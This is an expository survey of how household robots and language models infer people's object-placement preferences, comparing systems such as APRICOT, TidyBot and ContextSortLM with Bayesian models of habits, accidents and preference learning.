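APRICOT, Wang and colleagues' system for loading a fridge, explicitly updates the probabilities of a user's possible placement preferences. A language model proposes five preferences that each fit two demonstrations by the user, and each preference starts with a probability of 1/5. The system then drafts a plan for each preference and has a language model score every plan under every preference, from 0 to 1.

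If one plan does nearly as well as the best available plan under all the likely candidate preferences, the robot carries it out, since it doesn't need to know which candidate is right. The system stops asking questions when the expected shortfall is at most 0.07. Otherwise, it considers 20 yes-or-no questions that a language model has prepared and picks the one with the greatest expected information gain. It estimates the likelihood of each answer by having a language model play a user with each candidate preference.

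Suppose the user would answer "yes" with probability 0.9 under two of the five candidates and 0.1 under the other three (these figures are also illustrative). A "yes" then raises the probability of each of the two from 0.20 to 0.43 and lowers that of each of the other three to 0.05. The language models take nearly ten minutes to prepare everything, but the system can then choose each question almost instantly.

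Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 computer-generated cases, with another language model simulating the user. Some preferences specified a shelf for each kind of food, and others included exceptions or conditions. The table's question counts for the two interactive alternatives are calculated from the percentage savings the researchers report.

| Method | Correct preference | Average questions |
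|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |
| Same candidates, language model manages the questions | 43% | About 4.0 |
| Language model manages everything | 39% | About 7.7 |
| Language model summarises the demonstrations | 35% | 0 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison, because both methods had the same candidates and plans. Explicitly computing the posterior identified 15 more preferences out of 100 with about half as many questions. The language models in this study are now old, and a current one might manage the questions much better.

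In 26% of APRICOT's 42 failures, the true preference was not among the five candidates, so no answer could have led the system to it. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how badly the chosen plan can do, but the proof assumes that one candidate is equivalent to the true preference. Another 21% of the failures came from incorrect answers by the simulated user, which a real person might give less often. For the more complicated preferences, asking more questions eventually lowered accuracy, since each wrong answer moved the posterior in the wrong direction. In 19% of the failures, the language model categorized items differently from the test, such as whether tomatoes are fruit or vegetables, and real households' categories could differ from a language model's in the same way.

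APRICOT also tested its planner on a real robot in nine scenarios. In the most crowded fridges, it found room for 96% of the objects, and 89% of the placements satisfied the preference APRICOT had inferred.

The equal starting probabilities avoid one form of double counting, because the system has already used the demonstrations to select the candidates. But they also ignore how common each preference is. The language model's general knowledge affects which five candidates it proposes, but a natural rule such as "dairy on the top shelf" then gets the same starting probability as a contrived one that happens to fit. A designer could instead ask the model how common each habit is among people in general, without showing it the demonstrations, and weight the candidates accordingly. The robot might then need fewer questions in ordinary homes and more in unusual ones.

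## Giving the language model examples from the home

To use Bayes' rule, someone has to list the hypotheses and supply a likelihood for each. A much simpler method is to write the household's placements into a language model's prompt and ask where the new object goes. The model can then combine those examples with its general knowledge when it answers. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up a pattern from the text in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The method requires no data from other homes and works for any object that has a name.

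However, the designer no longer sets the prior strength. The model's training and the wording of the prompt determine how many loaves have to appear in the fridge before the model departs from common practice, and the designer can only find out that number by testing.

### From placements to a rule

In TidyBot, Wu and colleagues write the user's examples as computer code, because language models have read a great deal of code and a program can easily parse the answer. For the household that chills its bread, the prompt would look something like this:

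```
objects = ["sliced loaf", "rice", "bread rolls", "pasta"]
receptacles = ["fridge", "cupboard"]
pick_and_place("sliced loaf", "fridge")
pick_and_place("rice", "cupboard")
pick_and_place("bread rolls", "fridge")
pick_and_place("pasta", "cupboard")
# Summary:
```

The model completes the last line, perhaps with "Put baked goods in the fridge and dry goods in the cupboard". A second prompt contains this summary, the new objects and the list of places, and ends partway through a command for the first new object. If that object is a packet of crumpets, the model should complete the command with the fridge.

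General knowledge affects the answer at both stages. When the model writes the summary, it has to choose between "baked goods", "things that grow mould" and any other description that fits the loaf and the rolls. General knowledge guides this choice, as a prior over placement rules would. When the model applies the summary, it uses general knowledge to classify crumpets as baked goods. Where people usually keep crumpets should matter much less at this stage, because the rule already specifies a place.

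The second prompt leaves out the placements behind the rule, so the amount of evidence is lost. One loaf in the fridge and forty can lead to the same rule. Exceptions can also be lost. When Wu and colleagues had the model use its own summaries to place the objects the user had given as examples, it got 91.8% of them right, while a program that looked up the examples would have got them all right.

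### Common sense against examples

The researchers tested this on 96 written scenarios, divided equally among living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five receptacles, with two example objects and two new objects for each, for a total of 672 new objects. Scenarios had an average of 3.5 receptacles, so a random choice would be right about 30% of the time. The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.

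| Method | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model, common sense only | 45.6% |
| Copy the most similar example, using WordNet (a hand-made database of word meanings) | 67.5% |
| Copy the most similar example, using RoBERTa embeddings | 77.8% |
| Language model with examples, no summary | 78.5% |
| Copy the most similar example, using CLIP embeddings (from a model trained on images and captions) | 83.7% |
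| Language model with examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The score for common sense is low partly because Wu and colleagues wrote the preferences to cover many different ways of sorting things. One preference, for example, puts shirts on the sofa and all other clothes in the closet, which a robot could not predict from general knowledge. The benchmark shows that examples help a great deal when preferences are fairly arbitrary, but it does not measure how often real households have such preferences.

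Comparing the two ways of using the examples is more informative, because the model had the same placements in both. Without a summary, it tended to put new objects in sensible places that weren't where this user wanted them, as we would expect if it gave common practice too much weight. General knowledge alone scored 45.6%, and a correctly stated preference scored 97.5%. The bare examples closed 63% of that gap, and the examples with a summary closed 88%.

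Wu and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. The summary may also help because it turns an implicit pattern into something like an instruction, and chat models are trained extensively to follow instructions. The summary helped most when the user sorted things by function, such as putting winter clothes in one place and summer clothes in another, where it raised accuracy from 75.7% to 93.9%. Sorting by attributes such as material remained the hardest, with 85.6% accuracy.

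A model with better common sense wasn't necessarily better at personalisation. Google's PaLM 540B scored 49.6% without examples, slightly above text-davinci-003, but only 75.7% with summaries, the same as text-davinci-002, an older version of GPT-3. The older GPT-3 models often listed the example objects instead of grouping them, and a list of a loaf and some rolls doesn't cover crumpets. Some summaries also merged places, for example by turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers".

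Forty people from the researchers' institutions compared the summary method's placements with those of the CLIP method. They preferred the summary method in 46.9% of 960 comparisons and the CLIP method in 19.1%, and rated the two equally good in the rest. They judged whether the placements fitted somebody else's invented preferences, so the study tests how well the methods generalise, not whether people would want the placements in their own homes.

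On a real robot in eight test rooms, TidyBot put 85.0% of objects in the right receptacle. The summary also helped the robot recognise objects. CLIP recognised 95.5% of the objects when it chose among the few categories in the summary, but 70.7% when it chose among the names of everything in the scenario. A robot that only has to distinguish baked goods from dry goods can put crumpets away without identifying them as crumpets. Relying on broad categories would make exceptions harder to follow, since a household that chills its bread but not its scones needs a robot that can tell them apart.

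### What real people's arrangements look like

TidyBot's users give their examples deliberately, and the examples in its benchmark all follow a rule. PARSEC, a benchmark by Ramachandruni and Chernova, uses arrangements made by 72 online workers. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one of 15 environments, which were kitchen pantries, bathroom cabinets, bedroom dressers, fridges and display shelves. The objects came from 93 categories. For each test, the researchers took one of a worker's arrangements, removed some or all of the objects, and had a system put them back. The system was given the worker's other five arrangements and whatever remained in the sixth.

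This produced about 110,000 test cases from 432 arrangements. Many cases differ only in which objects are missing, so the number of workers is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

The same workers' fridge arrangements were less consistent than ones generated from fixed rules, and the workers also differed from each other in more varied ways. The comparison covered only five workers and two sets of rules, but it suggests a difficulty for any system that summarises a household in one rule. If someone put the bread in the fridge four times and on the counter once, a rule taken from a single arrangement might mention either place, and rules taken from all five would contradict each other.

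Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, ContextSortLM, deals with this in three steps. A language model first writes a set of rules for each past arrangement, much as TidyBot does. In a separate call, the model merges these rules into a table that can list several valid places for the same kind of object. The system then writes the current arrangement as a series of completed placement commands, adds the table, and has the model write the commands for the new objects.

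For the household in the kitchen example, the history in the table might narrow the options for bread to the fridge's top shelf and the counter. The choice between them then depends on the current scene. If the half loaf and the butter are on the top shelf today, the new loaf should go there too.

### Scores on unfamiliar kinds of storage

The researchers divided the environments into three types: a vertical stack of identical shelves, a grid of identical shelves, and storage with different kinds of surface, such as a fridge with shelves and drawers. The table shows the share of objects that each method put exactly where the worker had, in types of environment absent from its training data.

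| Method | Household evidence used | Stack | Grid | Mixed surfaces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | History and current scene | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT without questions | History and current scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot | One past arrangement, chosen at random | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | Current scene | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
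| Collaborative filtering | History | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The first three methods used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and had no training on PARSEC. This version of APRICOT writes a single description of the worker's preferences without asking the worker any questions. ConSOR matches a new object to the contents of each container, and the collaborative filter relies on people with similar habits. Both learned from arrangements in the other types of environment.

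Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that a system should use both the history and the current scene. Their results are consistent with this, but the comparison with TidyBot doesn't isolate the effect. TidyBot received one past arrangement while the two leading methods received five, so some of their advantage could come from the extra history. ConSOR had no history, but it also had no large language model. A fairer test would give the same model the history alone, the scene alone, and then both.

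The difference between ContextSortLM and APRICOT is easier to interpret because both had the same evidence and language model. ContextSortLM's lead was smallest for stacked shelves, at 0.04, and largest for mixed surfaces, at 0.09. The researchers think APRICOT's text descriptions were too general, so it put too many similar objects together, which matters more when a worker has spread things over many surfaces.

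TidyBot's score of 0.44 is less than half its score on its own benchmark. The two tests differ in several ways, including the number of examples that bear on each new object, so the inconsistency of real people may not explain the whole drop. Some of the errors are also harmless. A worker who keeps all the mugs together may not care whether they are on the left or the right shelf, but the score counts a mug on the other shelf as wrong. When the researchers checked only whether the right objects were together, every method made fewer errors in sparsely filled environments.

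### What the raters thought

The researchers recruited 108 online raters to see whether the scores matched people's judgment. The raters studied a worker's past arrangements, wrote a summary of them, and then compared what four methods had done with the same objects. Three raters judged each of the 36 cases, and the researchers only included cases where all four methods gave different answers.

For mixed surfaces, 60.7% of raters thought ContextSortLM's arrangement perfectly matched the worker's preferences, compared with 7.1% for APRICOT. APRICOT did slightly better for identical shelves: for stacks it got 45.2% to ContextSortLM's 40.5%, and for grids 43.2% to 37.8%. TidyBot and ConSOR got between 21% and 29% in every type of environment. Raters could accept more than one arrangement or none, and for the grids 27% accepted none.

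These percentages come from few people. The ones for mixed surfaces are consistent with about 28 raters, so APRICOT's 7.1% would be two people. When the raters ranked the four arrangements, only two of the differences involving ContextSortLM were statistically significant. It ranked above TidyBot for stacked shelves and above APRICOT for mixed surfaces. The raters tolerated most variations in placement and objected mainly when something irrelevant took up a place with an obvious purpose, such as the vegetable drawer or a shelf within easy reach. A robot could probably avoid many of these errors with common sense about the places, even if it knew little about the household.

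### When the table of valid places misleads

ContextSortLM had the lowest average error however full the environment was, but its results varied widely in crowded environments. The researchers found that in these it relied too heavily on its table and sometimes put dissimilar objects together, even though the current scene contained plenty of evidence about what belonged where. ConSOR did relatively well in crowded environments. Ramachandruni and Chernova suggest using a language model to filter the history and a specialised model to resolve conflicts with the current scene. Collin and Ayub's more recent hybrid of a small household model and a language model improves on ContextSortLM.

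The other weakness is that one misplaced object can affect the table. If someone once left a coffee mug in the fridge by accident, the table may list the fridge as a valid place for mugs, because it doesn't distinguish between a place someone uses every day and one they used once.

Pseudo-counts would handle this better. Suppose the population prior for mugs is 0.95 for the cupboard and 0.05 for the fridge, and κ is 5. After five sightings in the cupboard and one in the fridge, the fridge's share is (0.25 + 1)/(5 + 6), or about 0.11, so the robot would still put the next mug in the cupboard. Adding the number of sightings to each entry in the prompt's table could give part of this benefit, but only if the language model used the numbers sensibly.

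### Does the model treat examples as evidence?

Several theorists have argued that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, with the prompt updating a prior that the model acquired in training. If so, a designer could leave the arithmetic to the model. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this using the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner satisfies when the order of the observations doesn't matter:

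p(next observation = z | data) = p(k-th future observation = z | data), for every k

Imagining more data shouldn't change a prediction on average. The pseudo-count model for bread satisfies this. With κ at 5 and four loaves in the fridge, it gives the fridge a share of 4.5/9 = 0.50. If an imagined fifth loaf is drawn from the model's own prediction, half the time it is in the fridge and the share rises to 5.5/10 = 0.55, and half the time it is somewhere else and the share falls to 4.5/10 = 0.45, so the average is still 0.50. If a language model's average rose to 0.60, imagined data alone would have raised its confidence in the fridge.

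The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In one experiment, each model saw 50 flips of a coin that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then continued the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models behaved much as a Bayesian reference model would, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models departed from the reference more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the test except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from the reference in an experiment with written records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

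Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The practical consequence is more limited for a household robot, because it predicts where one loaf goes and then sees what the household does with it. It has no reason to continue a sequence through 100 imaginary loaves. The results for short sequences are more relevant to the robot, and they were mostly good for coin flips. But the findings undermine any method that feeds a model's answers back to it over many rounds, including Zhu and Griffiths' method for eliciting priors.

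The researchers also measured how uncertainty shrank as the models saw more data. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few coin flips. This is more worrying, since a household often provides only a few observations. If a model violates the martingale property, its answers can also depend on the order of the evidence, so listing the same five photographs of a kitchen in a different order could change the answer. A designer can check for this by shuffling the list, and can average over several orders if the answers differ.

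### Inferring what a user wants from their choices

The task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the household problem than the coin experiments are, because the model has to work out what somebody wants. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each feature and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum, which is the same kind of reward function as θᵀf(s).

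The researchers simulated 624 users, each with a different set of weights, and ran five rounds per user. After each round, they tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. They compared the language models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probabilities for all 624 sets of weights and updates them exactly. A random choice would be right 33% of the time.

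| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People (with 48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, although Llama 3 70B improved more than the human participants did. Running 30 rounds instead of five made no difference for Gemma 2 9B, nor did asking it to reason step by step. All of these models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length would do.

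Gemma's recommendations failed partly because they didn't use everything it had learned about the user. When the researchers wrote the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user into Gemma's prompt, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. They then asked Gemma to rate how much the user cared about each feature and had an ordinary program pick the flight from those ratings. The program picked the right flight 48% of the time when Gemma had only the user's choices to go on, and 62% when it also had the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions.

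The same division of labour helped GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not Qwen 2.5 7B. In a household robot, the language model would estimate how likely each placement rule is, and a separate program would choose the shelf.

### Users who differ from the default

A preference for keeping bread in the fridge goes against a fairly strong default. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without special training often use simple assumptions about users, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. The model has to override any assumption that is wrong for a particular user.

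To check whether this happens, Qiu and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B predict a user's preferences without any information about the user, then measured how far each simulated user was from that prediction. After five rounds, Gemma's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional unit of distance, and the most unusual users were about 2 units away. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy hardly depended on how far a user was from its own starting point. The researchers also tracked the probabilities assigned to possible preferences, round by round, for one user with unusual tastes. The Bayesian Assistant gradually settled on the right preferences, while Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already ruled out.

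Qiu and colleagues got quite different results with real users. They had 500 participants state their preferences and choose flights. The untrained language models did well after a single round and then didn't improve. The researchers attribute this to people having predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights, so a guess based on the default is usually right.

A test on typical users can make a model seem good at personalisation when it is only good at guessing what most people want. TidyBot's benchmark has the opposite bias, since its preferences vary too much for such guesses to be of much use. A test of whether a household robot adapts would have to report results separately for households that follow common practice and households that don't.

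In TidyBot, a weaker model followed unusual preferences most of the time, but its task was simpler than the one in the flight experiment. Every place in TidyBot's scenarios comes with two examples of what belongs there, so the model mainly has to recognise which examples the new object resembles. In the flight task, no single choice reveals the user's weights, so the model has to combine several choices to estimate them. Keeping the next loaf where the last one was is like the TidyBot task. Working out where someone's peanut butter goes is more like the flight task if they trade off easy access against having things beside whatever they use them with.

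### Training a model to update

Language models can be trained to update better. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant recommended the flights, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. They compared this "Bayesian teaching" with training on an assistant that always gave the right answer. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was right 76% of the time with Bayesian teaching and 61% of the time with the other training. The figures were 75% and 62% for Llama 3 8B, and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

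In the first round, nobody could infer the correct answer from the conversation, so an assistant that always gives it demonstrates something the model can't learn to infer. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses are better training data, even when they are wrong, because each is the best guess given what the user has done so far. Random mistakes didn't have this benefit. A model trained on correct answers with 40% of them replaced by random wrong ones barely improved on the original model.

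The training also carried over to other tasks. On a simulated shopping site with real products, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%, though it had trained only on flights. This is encouraging for household robots, because a designer could write a small artificial world of shelves and placement rules, compute the exact posterior, and train a language model on the result. It is not yet known whether the skill would transfer from such a world to a real kitchen.

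The trained Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant when between 10% and 60% of a user's choices were random errors. The Bayesian Assistant computes its posterior exactly, but its likelihood wrongly assumes that users never make mistakes, so one careless choice can rule out the user's true preferences. A tidying system that assumed every object was where the household wanted it would have the same problem if a guest left a loaf in the wrong place.

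Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the training had changed in Gemma 2 9B. The version with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers and close to chance for the original. When the Bayesian version disagreed, it put an average probability of 52% on the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% on its last choice, so its errors were mostly near misses. The order of the user's earlier choices made no significant difference to either trained version.

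Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple linear models, known as probes, to read the probabilities of the user's preferences from the networks' internal activity. In both trained versions, these probabilities became readable in the middle layers, and they were closer to the exact posterior in the Bayesian version. When the researchers transferred the probabilities from the Bayesian version to the version trained on correct answers, the latter's recommendations improved but were still worse than the Bayesian version's. The version trained on correct answers therefore estimated the user's preferences less accurately and made less use of its estimates.

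### Measuring a prompted model's prior strength

A designer who can't retrain the model can at least measure how it responds to household evidence. Suppose its probability that a household keeps bread in the fridge is 0.10 with no examples and 0.70 after one loaf there (these figures are illustrative). Putting them into the pseudo-count formula gives

(0.10κ + 1) / (κ + 1) = 0.70, so κ = 0.5

With this κ, the probability after four loaves on separate shopping trips should be (0.05 + 4)/4.5 = 0.90. If the model still gives 0.70, it has updated on the first example but not on the later ones, as most of the models did with flights. If it gives 0.10 throughout, it is relying only on common practice.

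A single κ won't describe every model, because a model that reasons in terms of placement rules will update faster for some objects than for others. The designer should therefore repeat the measurement for several kinds of object, using examples that follow common practice and examples that don't. A model may be behaving reasonably if it becomes confident after seeing one loaf on the counter but needs to see ten in the fridge, since bread is less likely to be kept in the fridge. The designer can use the formula to work out how much of that difference the prior can justify.

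## Telling an unusual preference from a mess

Even with a strong prior, a robot has to decide whether an arrangement shows what the household wants or is just a mess. A robot that finds a mug on a bookshelf could follow common sense and return it to the kitchen, or follow the state of the home and infer that this household keeps mugs there. Either policy can fail. Kant and colleagues' majority standard counts the mug as misplaced in every home, even one that keeps mugs on the bookshelf, while Ramachandruni and Chernova's ContextSortLM may accept the bookshelf as a valid place after a single stray mug.

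### Habit or accident

Suppose the prior probability that a household keeps mugs on the bookshelf is 0.02. If it does, the robot sees a mug there on 80% of its visits. If it doesn't, the robot still sees one there on 5% of visits, because people sometimes leave mugs lying around. (These figures are illustrative, as are the later ones for mugs.) This is a mixture model, in which the sightings come from one of two processes, a habit or a series of accidents. After one sighting,

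P(habit | mug) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

An accident is still the more likely explanation, but the habit is now about twelve times as probable as before. A second independent sighting multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16 again, which raises the probability of the habit to 0.84. Finding the shelf empty lowers the probability, and one such visit after the two sightings would bring it down to 0.52.

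The number of sightings needed to tell a habit from an accident depends heavily on how often accidents happen. With an accident rate of 5%, two sightings make the habit more likely than not. With a rate of 20% it takes three, and with 40% it takes six. This rate varies a lot between households. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* contrasts residents who always return things to fixed storage with residents who tolerate clutter and keep moving things. A robot could estimate the rate from objects whose proper place is almost certain, such as forks. If it often finds forks on the sofa, a mug on the bookshelf is only weak evidence of a habit.

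Studies in which people arrange things on request don't measure this rate. In *Desk Organization*, Rowe, Singhal and colleagues had 11 people arrange 30 desks each, and a model predicted the positions with over 90% accuracy. People clearly follow patterns when they arrange a desk, but the study didn't include things they had simply left out, such as a cup from the night before.

### Using common sense twice

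The prior affects what the robot predicts, and it can also affect which sightings the robot learns from. Suppose the robot first sets aside everything that is probably out of place, then learns the household's preferences from the rest. When it sees a mug on the bookshelf, the probability that the household keeps one there rises from 0.02 to 0.25. The robot therefore classes the mug as an accident and discards the sighting, which returns the probability to 0.02. The same thing happens at every later sighting, so the household could put a mug on the bookshelf every day for a year without the robot learning the habit.

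A designer could easily build this mistake into a prompt by asking a language model to list the objects that are out of place and then using only the other objects as examples of the household's preferences. The robot should instead keep the doubtful sightings and reconsider them together. If it takes the mug to the kitchen and the mug is back on the bookshelf the next day, someone chose to put it back, which is very useful evidence of a preference.

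Ten photographs of a mug that nobody has touched are much less useful. Suppose a mug on the shelf yesterday is still there today with probability 0.9 if the household keeps it there and 0.8 if someone forgot it. A second photograph then multiplies the odds that the household keeps it there by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which raises the probability only from 0.25 to 0.27. Sightings on different days are stronger evidence when something shows that the mug moved in between, such as an empty shelf on Tuesday or a different mug on Wednesday.

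An item that stays in place for a long time is better evidence of a preference in a home where someone tidies up every evening. If a mug kept there on purpose has a 0.9 chance of staying put each evening and a forgotten one has only a 0.5 chance, each evening the mug stays multiplies the odds that it was put there on purpose by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Five such evenings count for slightly more than one independent sighting.

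### Taking a closer look

Sometimes the robot can learn more by examining the object than by waiting for another sighting. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues) describes a robot that has to tidy a desk with an intricate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car on display. But if a bag hides part of the car, the robot can't tell whether it is a model with over 1,000 pieces or something a toddler put together.

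In their system, a language model receives a list of the objects and writes a question about each one, such as whether the car is made of Lego. It then picks the best camera angle for answering the question. The robot takes the photograph, a vision-language model answers, and the language model either writes more questions or chooses what to do with the object.

The researchers tested this on photographs of 308 objects on 70 untidy surfaces, mostly office desks. On average, 68% of the objects were too hidden in the wide photograph for people to answer the questions about them. The system used GPT-4 and chose among five ways of dealing with each object. After five rounds of questions, it outperformed a version that asked no questions by an average of 27.7%. It was also about 6% better than a version that asked questions but used only the wide photograph, without close-ups, though this difference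 wasn't statistically significant. People could answer many more of the questions with the close-ups, so better vision models might benefit more from them.

A close look at the mug could show that it holds warm tea, pens or a layer of dust. If it holds tea, someone is still using it, and if it holds pens, it is a pen holder, so the robot can't learn from either case where this household stores its mugs.

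Looking closely doesn't reveal what people want, however. Five annotators judged each object and agreed only 67% of the time on what to do. When Kwon and colleagues added personal preferences to the prompt for seven questions their system had answered wrongly, it got six right. But a participant had written those preferences after seeing the expected answers, so this was close to giving the system the answers. One preference allowed some dust on a game controller, and another allowed no dirt on a keyboard.

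### Why people put things where they do

A robot could also check whether an odd placement makes sense for a reason other than convention. Fashae and colleagues tested their four considerations by having 63 people drag objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room, participants arranged one set of objects from scratch and rearranged another. After every task they rated their satisfaction and their agreement with 12 statements, three for each consideration. One statement about convenience was "I placed each item based on my everyday routine".

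A factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together, supported four separate considerations. Together they explained 61% of the variation in the answers. For each consideration, the table shows how much the odds of higher satisfaction rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in its ratings, and how often participants mentioned it when explaining their satisfaction.

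| Consideration | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence (things used together) | 3.10 | 1.49 to 6.45 | 27% |
| Spatial practicality (fitting the space) | 3.01 | 1.67 to 5.44 | 57% |
| Habitual convenience (within easy reach) | 1.90 | 1.17 to 3.09 | 31% |
| Commonsense appropriateness (where others would look) | 1.62 | 0.91 to 2.90 | 7% |

Common sense was the only consideration without a statistically significant effect. That doesn't show it matters less than the others, because the intervals overlap and people who rated one consideration highly tended to rate the others highly too. Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense works as a filter that rules out unsafe or unhygienic places, and that the other considerations determine the choice among the rest. A robot could reasonably use such a filter to keep cleaning fluid away from food.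 But if the filter also ruled out everything unusual, the robot would again be counting common sense twice.

The participants' layouts differed a great deal, with an average similarity of 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical. For ten objects, that corresponds to two people agreeing on about four. Participants agreed more in the kitchen than in the living room.

The researchers also built a planner that weighs the four considerations according to a person's questionnaire answers. In the results they showed for four people, it put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the person had. It twice put a cushion in a decorative bowl. It also put potatoes on a metal rack when the participant kept them in the fridge, missing the kind of preference that a robot most needs to notice.

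For the mug, convenience is an ambiguous clue. A shelf beside an armchair is a handy place to keep a mug, but also a place where someone would absent-mindedly leave one. Suppose the handy position raises the prior for a habit from 0.02 to 0.10 and the accident rate from 5% to 20%. One sighting then gives a 0.31 probability of a habit, hardly more than the original 0.25. A coaster or a row of hooks would be better evidence, because people put those there on purpose.

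### When the cupboard is full

People may also put things in odd places because they have run out of room. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

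Simulated people chose routes across small grids with patches of lava, and the robot had a wrong list of the routes they could take. The table shows the robot's average regret, which is how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew people's real options.

| Robot's list of options | Person could choose the best option | Person could not |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | 0.04 | – |
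| Some false options added | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.00 | 2.06 |

The wrong list usually did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every case. A few very bad results caused the high average in the last row. These can happen when the person takes the least bad of several poor options and every other option on the robot's list is better. The robot then concludes that the person wanted the worst option on its list, and learns the opposite of their real preferences.

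The same could happen with the mug. Suppose the household puts it on the bookshelf because the cupboard is full and the only other free place is the floor. A robot that thinks the options were the cupboard, the draining rack and the bookshelf will infer that the household likes the bookshelf best, when they like it least of those three. If the robot's list also included the floor, it could at least partly explain the choice as a way of avoiding the floor. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a longer list, and checking with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

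The robot should look in the cupboard to rule out a lack of space. If there was room for the mug, space wasn't the reason. If the cupboard was full, the robot can wait until there is room and see where the next mug goes. A participant in Fashae and colleagues' study had a similar problem, and put many items on the coffee table because they wouldn't have kept those items in a living room at all.

### Automatic habits and lapses

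Psychologists use "habit" to mean something narrower than regular placement. *Pro-environmental habits* defines a habit as an automatic response to a cue, learned by repeating the response in a stable setting. *Creature of Habit* explains that a goal may start the behaviour, but the habit can continue without it. Someone who began putting their mug on the bookshelf because the kettle stood there might keep doing so long after the kettle has moved.

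*Pro-environmental habits* also describes habits as dependent on context, which suggests a way to identify them. If the household moves the armchair across the room, someone who puts a mug down automatically will probably start using whatever surface is now nearest, while someone who wants mugs on the bookshelf will carry the mug there.

Another test is whether people continue when the result gets worse. In one experiment, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while other people stopped. But *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* points out that the regulars may have felt that a film was incomplete without popcorn. If so, they still had a goal other than eating something tasty. Similarly, a person who keeps a mug in an inconvenient place might like looking at it.

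This distinction often doesn't matter for a robot that only has to put things where people will find them. If someone reaches for their mug on the bookshelf without thinking, moving it will annoy them whether or not they would defend keeping it there. The distinction matters more when people regret what they do.

Evans and colleagues model such people with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, carrying the mug back to the kitchen takes 4 units of effort, and a tidy living room the next day is worth 7. In the evening, the benefit is worth 7/2 = 3.5, less than the effort, so the mug stays on the shelf. A day earlier, the effort counted as 4/2 = 2 and the benefit as 7/3 ≈ 2.3, so the person intended to take it back.

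This can happen every evening, so the robot could collect dozens of independent sightings of a mug on the bookshelf, even though its owner wants it in the kitchen. The simple mixture model would then assign a probability near one to the household keeping mugs on the bookshelf, because it treats accidents as random and rare. Evans and colleagues avoid this by inferring people's preferences, beliefs and impatience together. Their model also distinguishes naive people, who expect to stick to their plans, from sophisticated ones, who foresee the temptation and take precautions, such as walking a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop.

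In a comparison of the model with people's judgments, 120 participants who knew that someone preferred the vegetarian café favoured explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. When someone had visited the doughnut shop twice and the café once, 54% of 50 participants thought the person preferred the café, close to the model's estimate of 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split.

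A robot can look for occasions when taking the mug back to the kitchen takes little effort. If the owner takes it whenever they are going there anyway, or clears the shelf before guests arrive, they probably don't want the mug on the shelf. The robot could also take the mug to the kitchen itself and see whether the owner brings it back. If they don't, that is some evidence that they didn't want it on the shelf, but they may just not have made the effort, so it may be easier to ask.

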